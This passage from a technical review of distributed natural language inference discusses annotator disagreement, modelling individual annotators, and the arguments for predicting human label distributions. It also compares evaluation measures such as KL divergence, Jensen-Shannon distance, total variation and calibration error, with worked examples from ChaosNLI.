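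We could obtain a label set by applying the same cut-off to a predicted distribution, but this does not guarantee a good set. Jiang and de Marneffe tried it with a model trained on distributions, marking a pair as disputed if more than one label passed 20%. The result was correct for 63.5% of test items, compared with 67.3% for a model trained directly on the four categories. The test favoured the second model because it used the categories that model was trained on, but the result is still a reason to train on sets when an application needs them.

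### Predicting each annotator's answer

A model can predict the label a particular annotator would choose, rather than an aggregate of everyone's labels. Averaging these predictions across annotators gives a distribution. Researchers call this approach perspectivist because it treats each annotator as having a perspective worth modelling.

Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, gave their models the annotator's identity along with the sentences. The simpler version added a personal adjustment to the scores for each label:

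softmax(h(x) + ρₐ)

Here h(x) contains the raw scores for the sentence pair, and ρₐ contains the adjustments for annotator a. An annotator who rarely chooses neutral, for example, would have a negative adjustment for that label on every pair. A more flexible version gave each annotator a separate scoring layer, so it could model differences in how annotators react to particular features of the sentences.

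One of Gantt and colleagues' datasets had 3,938 pairs, each labelled by 10 of 507 annotators, who chose from three labels. They used a scale on which 0 means doing no better than always choosing the most common label, and 1 is the best possible result for a model that has no information about who is answering.

| Model | Annotators seen in training | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores identity | 1.00 | 0.91 |
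| Adjustment for each annotator | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Separate scoring layer for each annotator | 1.17 | 0.42 |

Knowing the annotator helped mostly with people the model had already seen. On a second dataset, which had graded ratings, the model with personal adjustments scored 1.53 for known annotators but only 0.20 for new ones.

The separate scoring layers had no reliable advantage over the simple adjustments. Gantt and colleagues concluded that annotators differed mainly in how they used the response scale, and less in how they interpreted the sentences. They warned that their model may have missed the relevant features. Another reason for caution is that the sentences came from templates such as "Someone knew that something happened", which leave little room for the differences in background knowledge and interpretation that people report on MNLI pairs.

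*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two tasks on the same data. In one, teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item, and in the other they predicted each annotator's labels. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, including the labels from the first round of VariErr.

Predicting individual annotators' judgements is a good way to obtain a distribution, but not the only one. The three teams with the best overall results for distributions all built them from such predictions. On the NLI data, however, a team that did not predict individual annotators tied for first place. It used a language model to generate explanations for the possible labels and measured how much the explanations conflicted.

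Every annotator in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well the systems would predict the judgements of new annotators. VariErr also had only four annotators, so a system can learn each person's habits, which may reveal little about a large population.

Those habits are real but hard to detect in a single answer. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of VariErr's four annotators had written a label and explanation. It was right 56.5% of the time for a single answer, compared with 25% for guessing. When they averaged the data from 50 answers by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%. Predicting individuals therefore requires many answers from each person, with a record of who gave them.

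### Two populations with the same distribution

Two very different populations could have produced the 50–50 vote between entailment and neutral on the parachute pair:

- **Two camps.** Half the people are sure that someone with a huge parachute is falling to safety. The other half are sure that the caption leaves this open. Everyone would give the same answer if asked again.
- **Undecided people.** Everyone finds the two labels equally reasonable and picks one more or less at random. Many would choose differently if asked again.

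The expected distribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0) in both cases. More votes would not reveal which population is the real one, because each new vote has a 50% chance of being entailment in either population.

The arithmetic makes this clearer. Let r be the probability that a particular person chooses entailment, and p the average of r over the population. The variance of a single vote from a randomly chosen person then has two parts:

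p(1 − p) = average of r(1 − r) + variance of r

The first part comes from people's own indecision, and the second from differences between people. For the parachute pair, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If people fall into two camps, r is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest, so the whole total comes from differences between people. If everyone is undecided, r is 0.5 for each person, so it all comes from indecision. With one vote per person, we can estimate only the total, so we can't tell these two cases apart.

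| Target | Two camps | Undecided people |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Tie | Tie |
| Label set | Entailment and neutral | Entailment and neutral |
| Distribution | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Each person's label | Possibly predictable from earlier answers | Close to a coin toss |

Annotator-level prediction can separate the two cases only if people's answers to other pairs reveal which group they belong to. A more direct method is to ask the same people twice, let them choose several labels, or have them answer on a slider. The separate peaks in slider ratings and the many single-label answers in LiveNLI suggest that settled differences between people are common, but they do not show which explanation is right for the parachute pair.

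Jiang and de Marneffe give real examples showing that the same kind of distribution can mean different things. In the pair about Sir James's nod, each reader may estimate how likely he is to agree. The 63% vote for entailment could then reflect a degree of belief that many readers share.

In another example, the premise is that certain people cannot restrict the timing of a product's release "after it is issued", and the hypothesis leaves out those last four words. Readers who take the hypothesis to be about the time after issue can be certain that it is true, while those who take it to be about the time before cannot tell. The vote was 90 for entailment, 8 for neutral and 2 for contradiction, but the 90% does not measure any one person's confidence.

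Whether readers are undecided or disagree can affect how an author revises an instruction. If readers are undecided because a fact is missing, the author can add it. If some confidently read a phrase one way and others another, the author needs to reword it. The author could learn from a predicted 50–50 split that there was a problem, but not which change to make.

### What the distribution is useful for

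One argument for predicting the distribution is that it keeps minority readings visible. If a minority of 42 people out of 100 choose neutral, a correctly predicted distribution includes them, while the majority label leaves them out.

A second argument is that it passes uncertainty on to later decisions. Suppose a program summarises articles and has to decide whether to keep a sentence that may not follow from the source. As an invented example, let the cost be 10 for each reader who finds that an included sentence doesn't follow, and 1 for each reader who loses a sentence they would have accepted. If a share p of readers think the sentence follows, the average costs per reader are:

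- keep the sentence: 10 × (1 − p)
- remove the sentence: 1 × p

Keeping the sentence is better only if more than 10/11 of readers, or about 91%, choose entailment. If 60% choose it, keeping the sentence has an average loss of 4 and removing it has an average loss of 0.6. A program given only the majority label would keep the sentence.

Zhou and colleagues argue that people making more serious decisions, such as jury verdicts, hiring, university admissions and government policy, should know the range of opinions. In one of their examples, the premise describes a masked man climbing out of a jewellery shop through a broken window with a bag of expensive jewellery, and the hypothesis is that he is guilty of stealing. They also strongly oppose using current NLI models for such critical decisions, because the models' robustness and fairness are unsolved problems.

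A third argument is that predicting a distribution requires finer distinctions of meaning. For the premise "Look, there's a legend here" and the hypothesis "See, there is a well known hero here", 57 people chose entailment, 42 neutral and 1 contradiction. A model that answers "entailment" is scored as correct even if it has no information about other meanings of "legend". To predict the 42 neutral votes, it has to account for the doubt about whether "legend" means a hero here.

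This argument is plausible, but a good score doesn't prove understanding. A model could learn which kinds of sentence divide people, then spread its probabilities over the labels for those sentences without representing their different meanings.

Zhou and colleagues argue that predicted distributions would benefit juries, hiring and other applications, but they do not test this. Their experiments and the LeWiDi competition measured how closely models matched human votes, not whether people or programs make better decisions when they receive a distribution. The summarising example above shows only that a correct distribution would help if the harm from each error were known and depended on readers' opinions.

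Scoring models against single labels can also hide any benefit of learning from label variation, because a model gets no credit for recognising minority readings. Plank observed in 2022 that most papers with new methods for learning from this variation still scored them this way.

### Could stricter guidelines remove the disagreement?

If annotators disagree because the instructions are vague, it may be better to rewrite the instructions than to predict the disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* accepts this for some pairs. In one, the premise is that "you" are halfway to the subway when you decide to walk, and the hypothesis is that you wake up early and decide to walk instead of taking the subway. Annotators may disagree about when the decision happens, and an instruction about time could resolve the disagreement.

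Jayaweera and Dorr argue that clearer instructions would not remove ambiguity in the sentences themselves. As a rough guide to how common gaps in the guidelines are, the three categories for them in Jiang and de Marneffe's taxonomy cover at most 102 of the 450 ChaosNLI pairs, or 23%.

A very strict rule could reduce disagreement further. If entailment required certainty, many pairs with a likely but uncertain hypothesis should become neutral. But ChaosNLI's instructions already reserved entailment for statements that were "definitely correct", and annotators still disagreed about what was definite. A stricter rule would need examples and training as well as stronger wording.

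The right choice depends on what the data is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which surveys what people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which trains people to apply one view set out in the guidelines. It recommends that dataset builders choose one and say which. Predicting a distribution makes most sense for descriptive data. In prescriptive data, disagreement usually means that the guidelines are incomplete or an annotator misapplied them.

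Zhou and colleagues follow Manning in choosing the descriptive side. Strict rules would make annotators agree more, but the labels would reflect how well people apply the rules more than how they ordinarily read.

Jayaweera and Dorr have a further objection, that a distribution does not explain why people differ. They propose a system that works in four steps:

1. Detect whether a sentence pair is ambiguous.
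2. Identify the type of ambiguity.
3. Rewrite the pair so that each version has one meaning.
4. Predict a label for each version.

This would be more informative when a sentence has distinct meanings. It would not replace the distribution, because people may favour one meaning over another. If P(m) is the share of people who understand the pair in sense m, then

P(label) = Σₘ P(m) × P(label | m)

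Suppose 80% of readers take "he sobered" to mean sobering up from alcohol and conclude that he was drunk, while the other 20% think of other drugs and choose neutral. The distribution over entailment, neutral and contradiction is then (0.8, 0.2, 0). The four steps would give the two meanings and their labels, but not the share of readers who choose each.

Jayaweera and Dorr describe their proposal as a theoretical framework that still needs testing. They found no NLI dataset with labels for types of ambiguity and no system that could identify those types. They suggest starting from the rewritten sentences in AmbiEnt and the explanations in LiveNLI.

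### Whose judgements does the distribution describe?

The definition of distributed NLI refers to a large population, but the data comes from online workers who passed particular tests. These workers may differ from the public in age, education, language or experience with labelling tasks. A hundred votes reduce sampling noise, but they do not correct for a biased choice of people.

Xu and colleagues compare building a dataset to running a survey. They recommend deciding which population matters, setting quotas for different groups and recruiting through several channels. If dataset builders record annotators' backgrounds, they can also give more weight to under-represented groups afterwards.

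Weighting can change even the majority label. In an invented example, younger people make up 80% of annotators but only 50% of the population. If 60% of younger people and 30% of older people choose entailment, the shares are:

- among the annotators: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%
- in the population: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

Weights help only if the recorded characteristics are related to the answers, and the evidence for this is mixed. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the winning team in the LeWiDi competition gained almost nothing from demographic information, while another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. These results come from several tasks, including sarcasm and irony, so they do not directly measure how much background matters in NLI.

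An unrepresentative group of annotators also distorts the majority label, so this problem is not a reason to prefer the majority label over the distribution. But if a model tuned on ChaosNLI predicts 60% for a label, that is an estimate of how many people like the ChaosNLI annotators would choose it, and the data don't justify extending the estimate to people in general.

A distribution also doesn't show who holds which view. Two sentence pairs can both have a 50–50 split whether the same people chose entailment both times, perhaps because they accept weaker evidence, or mostly different people did.

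Plank recommends publishing each annotator's labels, as do Xu and colleagues. Others can then calculate the distribution, change the weights or look for groups. Plank suggests doing this even if it is possible for only a small part of a dataset, and including information such as how long each label took.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses labels from individual annotators to let the user choose whose judgements to predict. The system models every annotator in a dataset. The user chooses what kinds of people sit on a "jury", and the system repeatedly draws matching annotators and predicts their answers. A distribution that weights everyone equally also involves a choice about whose views count, but that choice is easier to overlook.

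This approach needs more data about each annotator, and someone still has to choose the jury. When a dataset has no annotator identities, or a system has to serve users it has no data on, predicting an overall distribution is more realistic.

### When most people are wrong

A large majority can make a poor inference. For example, 97 of 100 people accepted the hypothesis with "said the report" added. Jiang and de Marneffe note that this matters when developers use NLI to check automatic summaries. A summary that mentioned a made-up report would be inaccurate, but a model that correctly predicted human votes would accept it.

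People can also choose entailment because two sentences share many words. One premise says that something "sounds convincing" in the mouths of white townsfolk, and the hypothesis is that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. The premise doesn't say what they think, but 68 people chose entailment.

A label distribution describes people's judgements and doesn't test whether they are true. Knowing that most readers would accept the summary is useful to someone studying how readers understand it, but someone checking its accuracy needs a stricter standard. Similarly, in the jewellery example, the share of people who believe the masked man is guilty is not itself evidence of his guilt.

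The majority label is no improvement here, because it would also be entailment in both examples and would remove the few votes that might lead someone to look again. Expert labels or prescriptive guidelines would be better when accuracy matters more than how people ordinarily read the sentences.

This reply does not solve the problem of mistakes within the distribution. Plank calls separating errors from real variation an open challenge, and asks for more theoretical work on what distinguishes an error from a hard case. Until researchers agree on an answer, a model that matches human votes perfectly will also reproduce some slips and misreadings.

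### Is predicting a population a natural task?

People usually read a sentence and reach one conclusion about it, and they rarely see a hundred others answer the same question. A person who could not predict the distribution of answers might still understand the sentence perfectly well, so it may seem strange to expect a language model to predict it.

Zhou and colleagues accept that the task goes beyond modelling one person's reasoning, and describe the distribution as a "meta-view" of collective human intelligence. People do something similar when they expect a joke to confuse part of an audience, or reword an email that could offend someone. But these judgements are only rough guesses about whether others will differ, and do not require distinguishing a 60–40 split from a 70–30 one.

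The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat distributed NLI as a pure test of language understanding. A low score could mean that a model misunderstands the sentences, or that it understands them but is poor at estimating how many people would choose each label. The objection is weaker if the purpose is practical, since a weather forecaster's probabilities are useful even though each day's weather happens only once.

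It also points out that a model trained with one label per example rarely sees several answers to the same question. The model has to learn about disagreement from similar examples with different labels, or from the few examples with many votes.

### Variation as a value in itself

Most of these arguments treat variation as useful information, but Xu and colleagues call it a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. In their account, language technology researchers first treated variation as noise to remove, then as a signal that could improve models. They think researchers should now preserve it because it reflects the diversity of human values, whether or not it improves performance.

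Xu and colleagues mainly discuss preference data, in which people compare a language model's answers and developers use the choices to train it. They cite research on two such datasets in which people disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to error alone. One person may prefer a short answer and another a more sympathetic one. If developers combine these choices into a single label, they train the model to favour one group's preferences.

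The argument is weaker for many NLI pairs, because whether forty thousand people count as "many", or whether a nod means agreement, has little to do with anyone's values. It is stronger when the text concerns guilt, offence or politics, because the choice of label can favour one group's worldview. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that preserving variation takes money and computing power, so a developer still has to decide where it is worthwhile.

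A system can preserve variation in human judgements without outputting a distribution. Xu and colleagues give the example of a court, which must issue one binding ruling but can publish the dissenting judges' opinions with it. Similarly, an NLI system could output one label for a program to act on and keep the minority labels, with people's reasons for them, for anyone who later questions the decision.

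## How is a predicted distribution scored?

The definition of distributed NLI does not specify which divergence measure to use. Accuracy is not enough because it only checks whether the model's most probable label matches the majority label. Several measures compare the whole distributions, but they can rank the same two predictions differently.

An MNLI pair from Zhou and colleagues is a good example. The premise is that Professor Rogers began her career by clerking for a federal judge, Thomas Lambros. The hypothesis is that her career benefited from being a clerk to Thomas. A third of people chose entailment, probably because such a post usually helps a lawyer's career. Two-thirds chose neutral, since the premise doesn't mention any benefit. Two methods gave these predictions:

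| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.1617 | 0.8362 | 0.0021 |
| Re-calibration | 0.3063 | 0.5902 | 0.1035 |

Monte Carlo dropout runs a trained network several times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. Re-calibration divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number, the temperature, before applying softmax. Here the dropout prediction gives entailment half the probability it has in the human judgements. The re-calibrated prediction is close on entailment and neutral, but it gives contradiction 10%, although only one person in 100 chose it.

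### The main measures

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i and qᵢ is the model's probability for that label. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For each label, one takes the logarithm of the human share divided by the model's probability, then weights it by the human share. The result is zero if the distributions match. For the dropout prediction:

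KL = 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.1617) + 0.66 × ln(0.66/0.8362) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0021) ≈ 0.235 − 0.156 + 0.016 = 0.095

The unit is the nat, the equivalent of the bit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The re-calibrated prediction has a KL of 0.075, so it does better.

KL has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that somebody chose. Very confident predictions can therefore dominate an average. For the parachute pair, where judgements split 50–50 between entailment and neutral, a model that gives 99% to entailment and 1% to neutral has a KL of 1.61. If it gives 99.9% and 0.1% instead, the KL rises to 2.76, although each probability has changed by only 0.9 percentage points.

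Cross-entropy is closely related:

CE(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the human votes, doesn't depend on the model, so cross-entropy and KL always rank models in the same order on the same data. The drawback of cross-entropy is that a perfect prediction can score above zero. A perfect prediction for the parachute pair scores 0.69, while a model that gives only 60% to a label everybody chose scores 0.51, which looks better because it is lower.

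Total variation distance is easier to interpret:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move between labels to turn the prediction into the human distribution. It runs from 0 to 1. For the clerkship pair, it is 0.176 for dropout and 0.094 for re-calibration.

To calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance, one compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q):

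JS distance = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two. The midpoint gives some probability to every label that appears in either distribution, so the distance is always finite. Unlike KL, it is also the same in both directions. Nie and colleagues chose it as their main measure for these reasons and used KL as a second one.

| Measure (natural logs) | Dropout | Re-calibration | Better prediction |
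|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.095 | 0.075 | Re-calibration |
| Cross-entropy | 0.781 | 0.761 | Re-calibration |
| Total variation distance | 0.176 | 0.094 | Re-calibration |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.146 | 0.154 | Dropout |

### Why the rankings differ

The difference comes from the 10% that the re-calibrated prediction gives to contradiction. The table shows how much each label adds to the quantity under the square root in the Jensen-Shannon distance:

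| Label | Dropout | Re-calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.0147 | 0.0002 |
| Neutral | 0.0052 | 0.0010 |
| Contradiction | 0.0014 | 0.0224 |
| Total | 0.0213 | 0.0236 |

Nearly all of the re-calibrated prediction's score comes from contradiction, a label that almost nobody chose. KL weights each logarithm by the human share, so contradiction has a weight of only 0.01. The Jensen-Shannon distance also includes a term weighted by the model's probabilities, where contradiction has a weight of about 0.10. If we swap p and q in the KL formula, so that all the weights come from the model, dropout scores much better than re-calibration (0.079 against 0.153).

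Total variation distance treats a rise from 1% to 10% the same as one from 51% to 60%. By this measure, the re-calibrated prediction is clearly better than the dropout prediction, because it misplaces only 9 percentage points of probability rather than about 18.

The best of these answers depends on the purpose. The re-calibrated prediction is better for estimating how many readers would accept the hypothesis, but it would give a false alarm to someone who sends every pair with a 10% chance of contradiction to an editor. Zhou and colleagues report that both kinds of error are common: dropout tends to miss disagreement, and re-calibration sometimes gives too much probability to implausible labels.

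The Jensen-Shannon result for this pair is also fragile. If two of the people who chose neutral had chosen contradiction instead, the distances would be 0.169 for dropout and 0.107 for re-calibration, which would reverse their order. A difference of two votes in 100 can easily arise by chance, so comparisons between models should use averages over many pairs.

### Two meanings of "JSD"

Papers use "JSD" both for the Jensen-Shannon distance and for its square, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They also use different logarithms. The same two predictions can therefore have four different scores:

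| "JSD" of the clerkship predictions | Dropout | Re-calibration | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, natural logs | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.693 |
| Divergence, base-2 logs | 0.031 | 0.034 | 1 |
| Distance, natural logs | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.833 |
| Distance, base-2 logs | 0.175 | 0.185 | 1 |

Nie and colleagues use "JSD" to mean the Jensen-Shannon distance. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean the Jensen-Shannon divergence with base-2 logs, and subtracts the average from 1 so that a higher score is better.

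*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses both meanings. Its main text refers to the divergence, but the formula in its appendix is for the distance. Its scores on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI are around 0.08, and they are much more likely to be divergences than distances. If they were distances, the models would be almost as close to the human votes as a second group of 100 people, who had a distance of 0.070. An even three-way guess has an average distance of 0.302 on this data, which corresponds to an average divergence of at least 0.091, so a divergence of 0.08 would be only slightly better than guessing.

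Readers can sometimes work out which logarithm a paper used. A uniform guess over the three labels has a KL of log 3 − H(p). The pairs in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI have a mean entropy of 0.80 bits, so this guess should average a KL of 1.585 − 0.80 = 0.785 bits, or 0.544 nats. Nie and colleagues report 0.5457, so they must have used natural logs for KL, even though they give entropy in bits.

Converting from natural to base-2 logarithms multiplies a divergence by 1.44 and a distance by 1.20. Converting an average distance exactly to an average divergence requires the scores for individual pairs, because the square of an average is not the average of the squares.

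### Why calibration error misleads

Another common way to check a model's probabilities is to measure its calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into groups by the probability of the top label, then compare accuracy and average confidence in each group:

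ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total number.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, point out that calibration fails as a measure if "correct" means matching the majority label. Suppose people split 60–40 between two labels on every pair, and a model predicts the split perfectly. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only 60%. It therefore has a calibration error of 0.4 and appears badly underconfident. To reach an error of zero, it would have to give 100% to the majority label and nothing to the label that the other 40% of people chose.

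They tested this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI with RoBERTa, a neural language model that they trained on SNLI's single labels. They compared it with a re-calibrated version and with a perfect predictor that simply outputs the human vote shares:

| | RoBERTa | Re-calibrated RoBERTa | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
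| Correct ranking of all labels | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mean total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The perfect predictor has the worst calibration error of the three. Since it is always "correct", its error is 1 minus its average confidence. The size of that error implies that the majority label received about 75% of the votes on average.

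The last three rows are the alternatives that Baan and colleagues propose. All of them compare the model with people separately for each pair:

- **Ranking score:** the share of pairs on which the model puts the labels in the same order as the human votes. The researchers did not specify how to handle ties, such as the one on the parachute pair.
- **Entropy error:** the model's entropy minus the human entropy. A negative value means the model is too certain, and a positive value means it is not certain enough.
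- **Distribution error:** the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the human vote shares.

Both clerkship predictions rank the labels correctly. The human votes have an entropy of 0.99 bits, compared with 0.66 for dropout and 1.31 for re-calibration. Dropout's entropy is therefore about 0.33 bits too low, and re-calibration's is about 0.32 bits too high.

Re-calibration removed most of RoBERTa's calibration error but reduced the distribution error only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test data, so the calibration error was close to the lowest the method could achieve. Fewer predictions were very far from the human votes, but fewer also matched them almost exactly. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from being too certain to being too uncertain.

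Comparing each prediction with a randomly chosen person's label, instead of the majority label, would repair calibration error for a perfect predictor, which would then be right 60% of the time when it gave 60%. But a model could still appear perfectly calibrated while being wrong about every pair. Suppose everyone chooses entailment on half the pairs, and only 20% of people choose it on the other half. A model that predicts 60% entailment for every pair would match the overall average and so appear perfectly calibrated. This is a good reason to compare distributions pair by pair.

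### The correlation of model and human entropy

Some researchers also test whether a model is more uncertain about the pairs on which people disagree more. If hᵢ is the entropy of the human votes on pair i and gᵢ is the entropy of the model's prediction, the entropy correlation is

r = Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √(Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)² × Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)²)

where h̄ and ḡ are the averages over all pairs. A value of 1 means that the two entropies rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

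The correlation between model and human entropy is useful for finding the pairs most likely to divide people, but it ignores which labels they chose. If people split evenly between entailment and neutral, a model that splits evenly between neutral and contradiction has the right entropy. The correlation also does not detect a consistent error. A model whose entropy was always half the human value would have a correlation of 1. This measure can therefore only supplement those that compare probabilities directly.

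### How much error comes from sampling

A perfect model would not score zero on any of these distances, because researchers estimate the human distribution from a limited number of votes. We can approximate this sampling error for KL. Let p be the true distribution in the population, p̂ the shares among n randomly chosen people, and K the number of labels.

1. When p̂ is close to p, KL(p̂‖p) ≈ ½ Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ.
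2. The average value of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² is the variance of a sampled share, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n.
3. Substituting this gives ½ Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)/n. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of (1 − pᵢ) is K − 1.

The average KL of a perfect model is therefore about

(K − 1) / (2n)

With 100 votes, this is 2/200 = 0.01 nats for three labels and 0.005 nats for two labels, as in αNLI. Both are small compared with the scores of 0.095 and 0.075 for the clerkship predictions.

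The approximation is unreliable with four or five votes, because the shares are often far from the true ones. These are the exact averages for five votes:

| True distribution | Approximation (nats) | Exact average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.100 | 0.116 |
| 99–1 | 0.100 | 0.031 |
| 33–66–1 (the clerkship pair) | 0.200 | 0.150 |

The formula gives a value that is too low for an even split and three times too high for a near-unanimous pair. Even the exact floor for the clerkship pair, 0.150, is larger than the KL divergence of either prediction.

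A KL score from a dataset with five votes per pair is therefore not comparable with one from ChaosNLI. Fortunately, the sampling error has the same average effect on every model:

average KL(p̂‖q) = KL(p‖q) + average KL(p̂‖p)

The last term does not depend on the prediction q, so with enough pairs, KL will still rank two models correctly even if each pair has only a few votes. The scores will be higher and noisier than with 100 votes.

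### The estimated human bound

To find out how well a model could be expected to do, Nie and colleagues used the 200 examples from each part of ChaosNLI that a second group of 100 people had labelled. They scored one group's distribution against the other's, as if it were a model's prediction:

| | αNLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| KL divergence | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
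| Same majority label | 97% | 94% | 86% |

The two groups chose different majority labels for about one in seven MNLI pairs, even with 100 people in each group. No model should be expected to reach 100% accuracy on these pairs.

Chance alone could explain most of the Jensen-Shannon distances. By an approximation like the one above, two random samples of 100 people from the same population would be about 0.040 apart on average with two labels and 0.063 with three, as long as no label is very rare.

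A model can score better than the estimated human bound, because the bound compares two samples that both contain random error, while a model's prediction need not contain any. A model that predicted the true population shares exactly would have an average distance of about 0.028 with two labels and 0.044 with three.

The KL figures are harder to interpret. They are higher than the 0.01 to 0.02 that the approximation gives for two samples of 100. Rare labels may be responsible. If one person in the first group chooses a label and nobody in the second group does, the KL is infinite unless the researchers replace the zero with a small number, and the score then depends on that number.

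For a different human comparison, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each SNLI pair and treated the share of votes for each label as the prediction of a realistically good classifier. They did this twice, and the two sets of predictions had almost the same spread of errors, while RoBERTa made many more large errors. The test slightly favours the human samples, because the 20 votes are also among the 100 they are compared with.

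### Choosing a measure

Kurniawan and colleagues propose a measure called soft accuracy:

soft accuracy = (1/N) × Σ min(p, q), summed over all labels and all N examples

Soft accuracy takes the smaller of the human share and the model's probability for each label, then adds these up. The total is the share of the human distribution that the model predicted correctly. Averaged over pairs, it equals 1 minus the average total variation distance. The clerkship predictions score about 82% for dropout and 91% for re-calibration. Soft accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy if everyone agrees on every pair and the model is always certain.

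*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* reports that its proposed measure matched human preferences better than existing measures did, but the correlation was modest. The abstract of the journal version calls this measure soft micro F1. Soft accuracy is the special case for tasks with one label per answer. The paper also proposes a version that gives every label equal weight, so that a model cannot score well by being accurate only on the most common labels.

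Kurniawan and colleagues left KL and the Jensen-Shannon distance out of their comparison because they expected both to correlate strongly with measures they had included. That may be true across very different models, but it does not hold for every comparison. When Zhou and colleagues re-calibrated their αNLI model with 10 examples instead of 100, its KL got worse, from 0.162 to 0.197, while its Jensen-Shannon distance improved from 0.166 to 0.157. They had chosen the temperature to minimise KL, and that temperature was not the best one for the distance.

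Leonardelli and colleagues explain that earlier editions of the LeWiDi competition scored predictions with cross-entropy, which Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 has several counterintuitive properties. Rizzi and colleagues found the Manhattan and Euclidean distances more suitable for tasks with two labels, but warned that all the measures they studied had limitations with more than two. The 2025 competition used the Manhattan distance, Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which is twice the total variation distance. Because VariErr's annotators could choose several labels, the organisers adapted the measure to score each label separately.

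For ratings on an ordered scale, the competition used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the scale the probability has to move. If the person answered 5, a prediction of 4 scores better than a prediction of 1. The other measures in this section penalise mistaking entailment for contradiction no more than mistaking it for neutral. The Wasserstein distance could be used for NLI if neutral were treated as the midpoint between the other two labels, but its maximum depends on the length of the scale, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

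When there are few annotators, the Manhattan distance can give an overconfident model a better score than an accurate one. Suppose 90% of a population would give a certain label, and four random people judge the pair. All four will give the label about 66% of the time. A model that predicts the true figure of 90% will differ from the observed share by 0.131 on average, while a model that predicts 100% will differ by only 0.100.

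When a prediction is scored against only four votes, a model can improve its expected total variation distance by predicting something other than the true probabilities. Baan and colleagues list as an advantage of this distance that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model cannot do this. They are right if the prediction is compared with the true distribution, and nearly right with 100 votes. With KL and cross-entropy, the true distribution has the best average score however few people vote. Cross-entropy is therefore still useful on a dataset like VariErr for checking whether a low Manhattan distance comes from accurate predictions or overconfident ones.

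## Does a classifier trained on single labels already capture the distribution?

A neural classifier gives every label a probability, even if its training data has only one label per example. If these softmax probabilities already resembled the human vote shares, researchers would not need new methods or training data for distributed NLI. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski raised this possibility in 2019, and a mathematical argument supports it.

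### Why single labels could be enough in theory

Zhou and colleagues argue in an appendix that the best possible model predicts the full distribution even when it is trained on single labels. Suppose each training label comes from a randomly chosen reader. Training usually minimises −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to that label. Averaged over readers, the loss on a pair is the cross-entropy between the readers' label shares and the model's probabilities, which is lowest when the two match. If readers split 60–40, a model that predicts 60–40 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives 99% to the more popular label has an average loss of 1.85, because it gives only 1% to the label that 40% of readers choose.

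Each training pair normally has one label rather than labels from several readers. A large network can reduce its loss by predicting each of those labels with near-certainty. It can learn about disagreement only from similar pairs that have different labels.

The labels in SNLI and MNLI also come mostly from the people who wrote the hypotheses. Zhou and colleagues treat them as roughly equivalent to labels from individual annotators, but a writer asked for a "definitely correct" sentence already knew the intended answer. A model trained on these labels learns to predict what the writer intended, and readers may be much less certain of the label than the writer was.

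### BERT's probabilities and people's ratings

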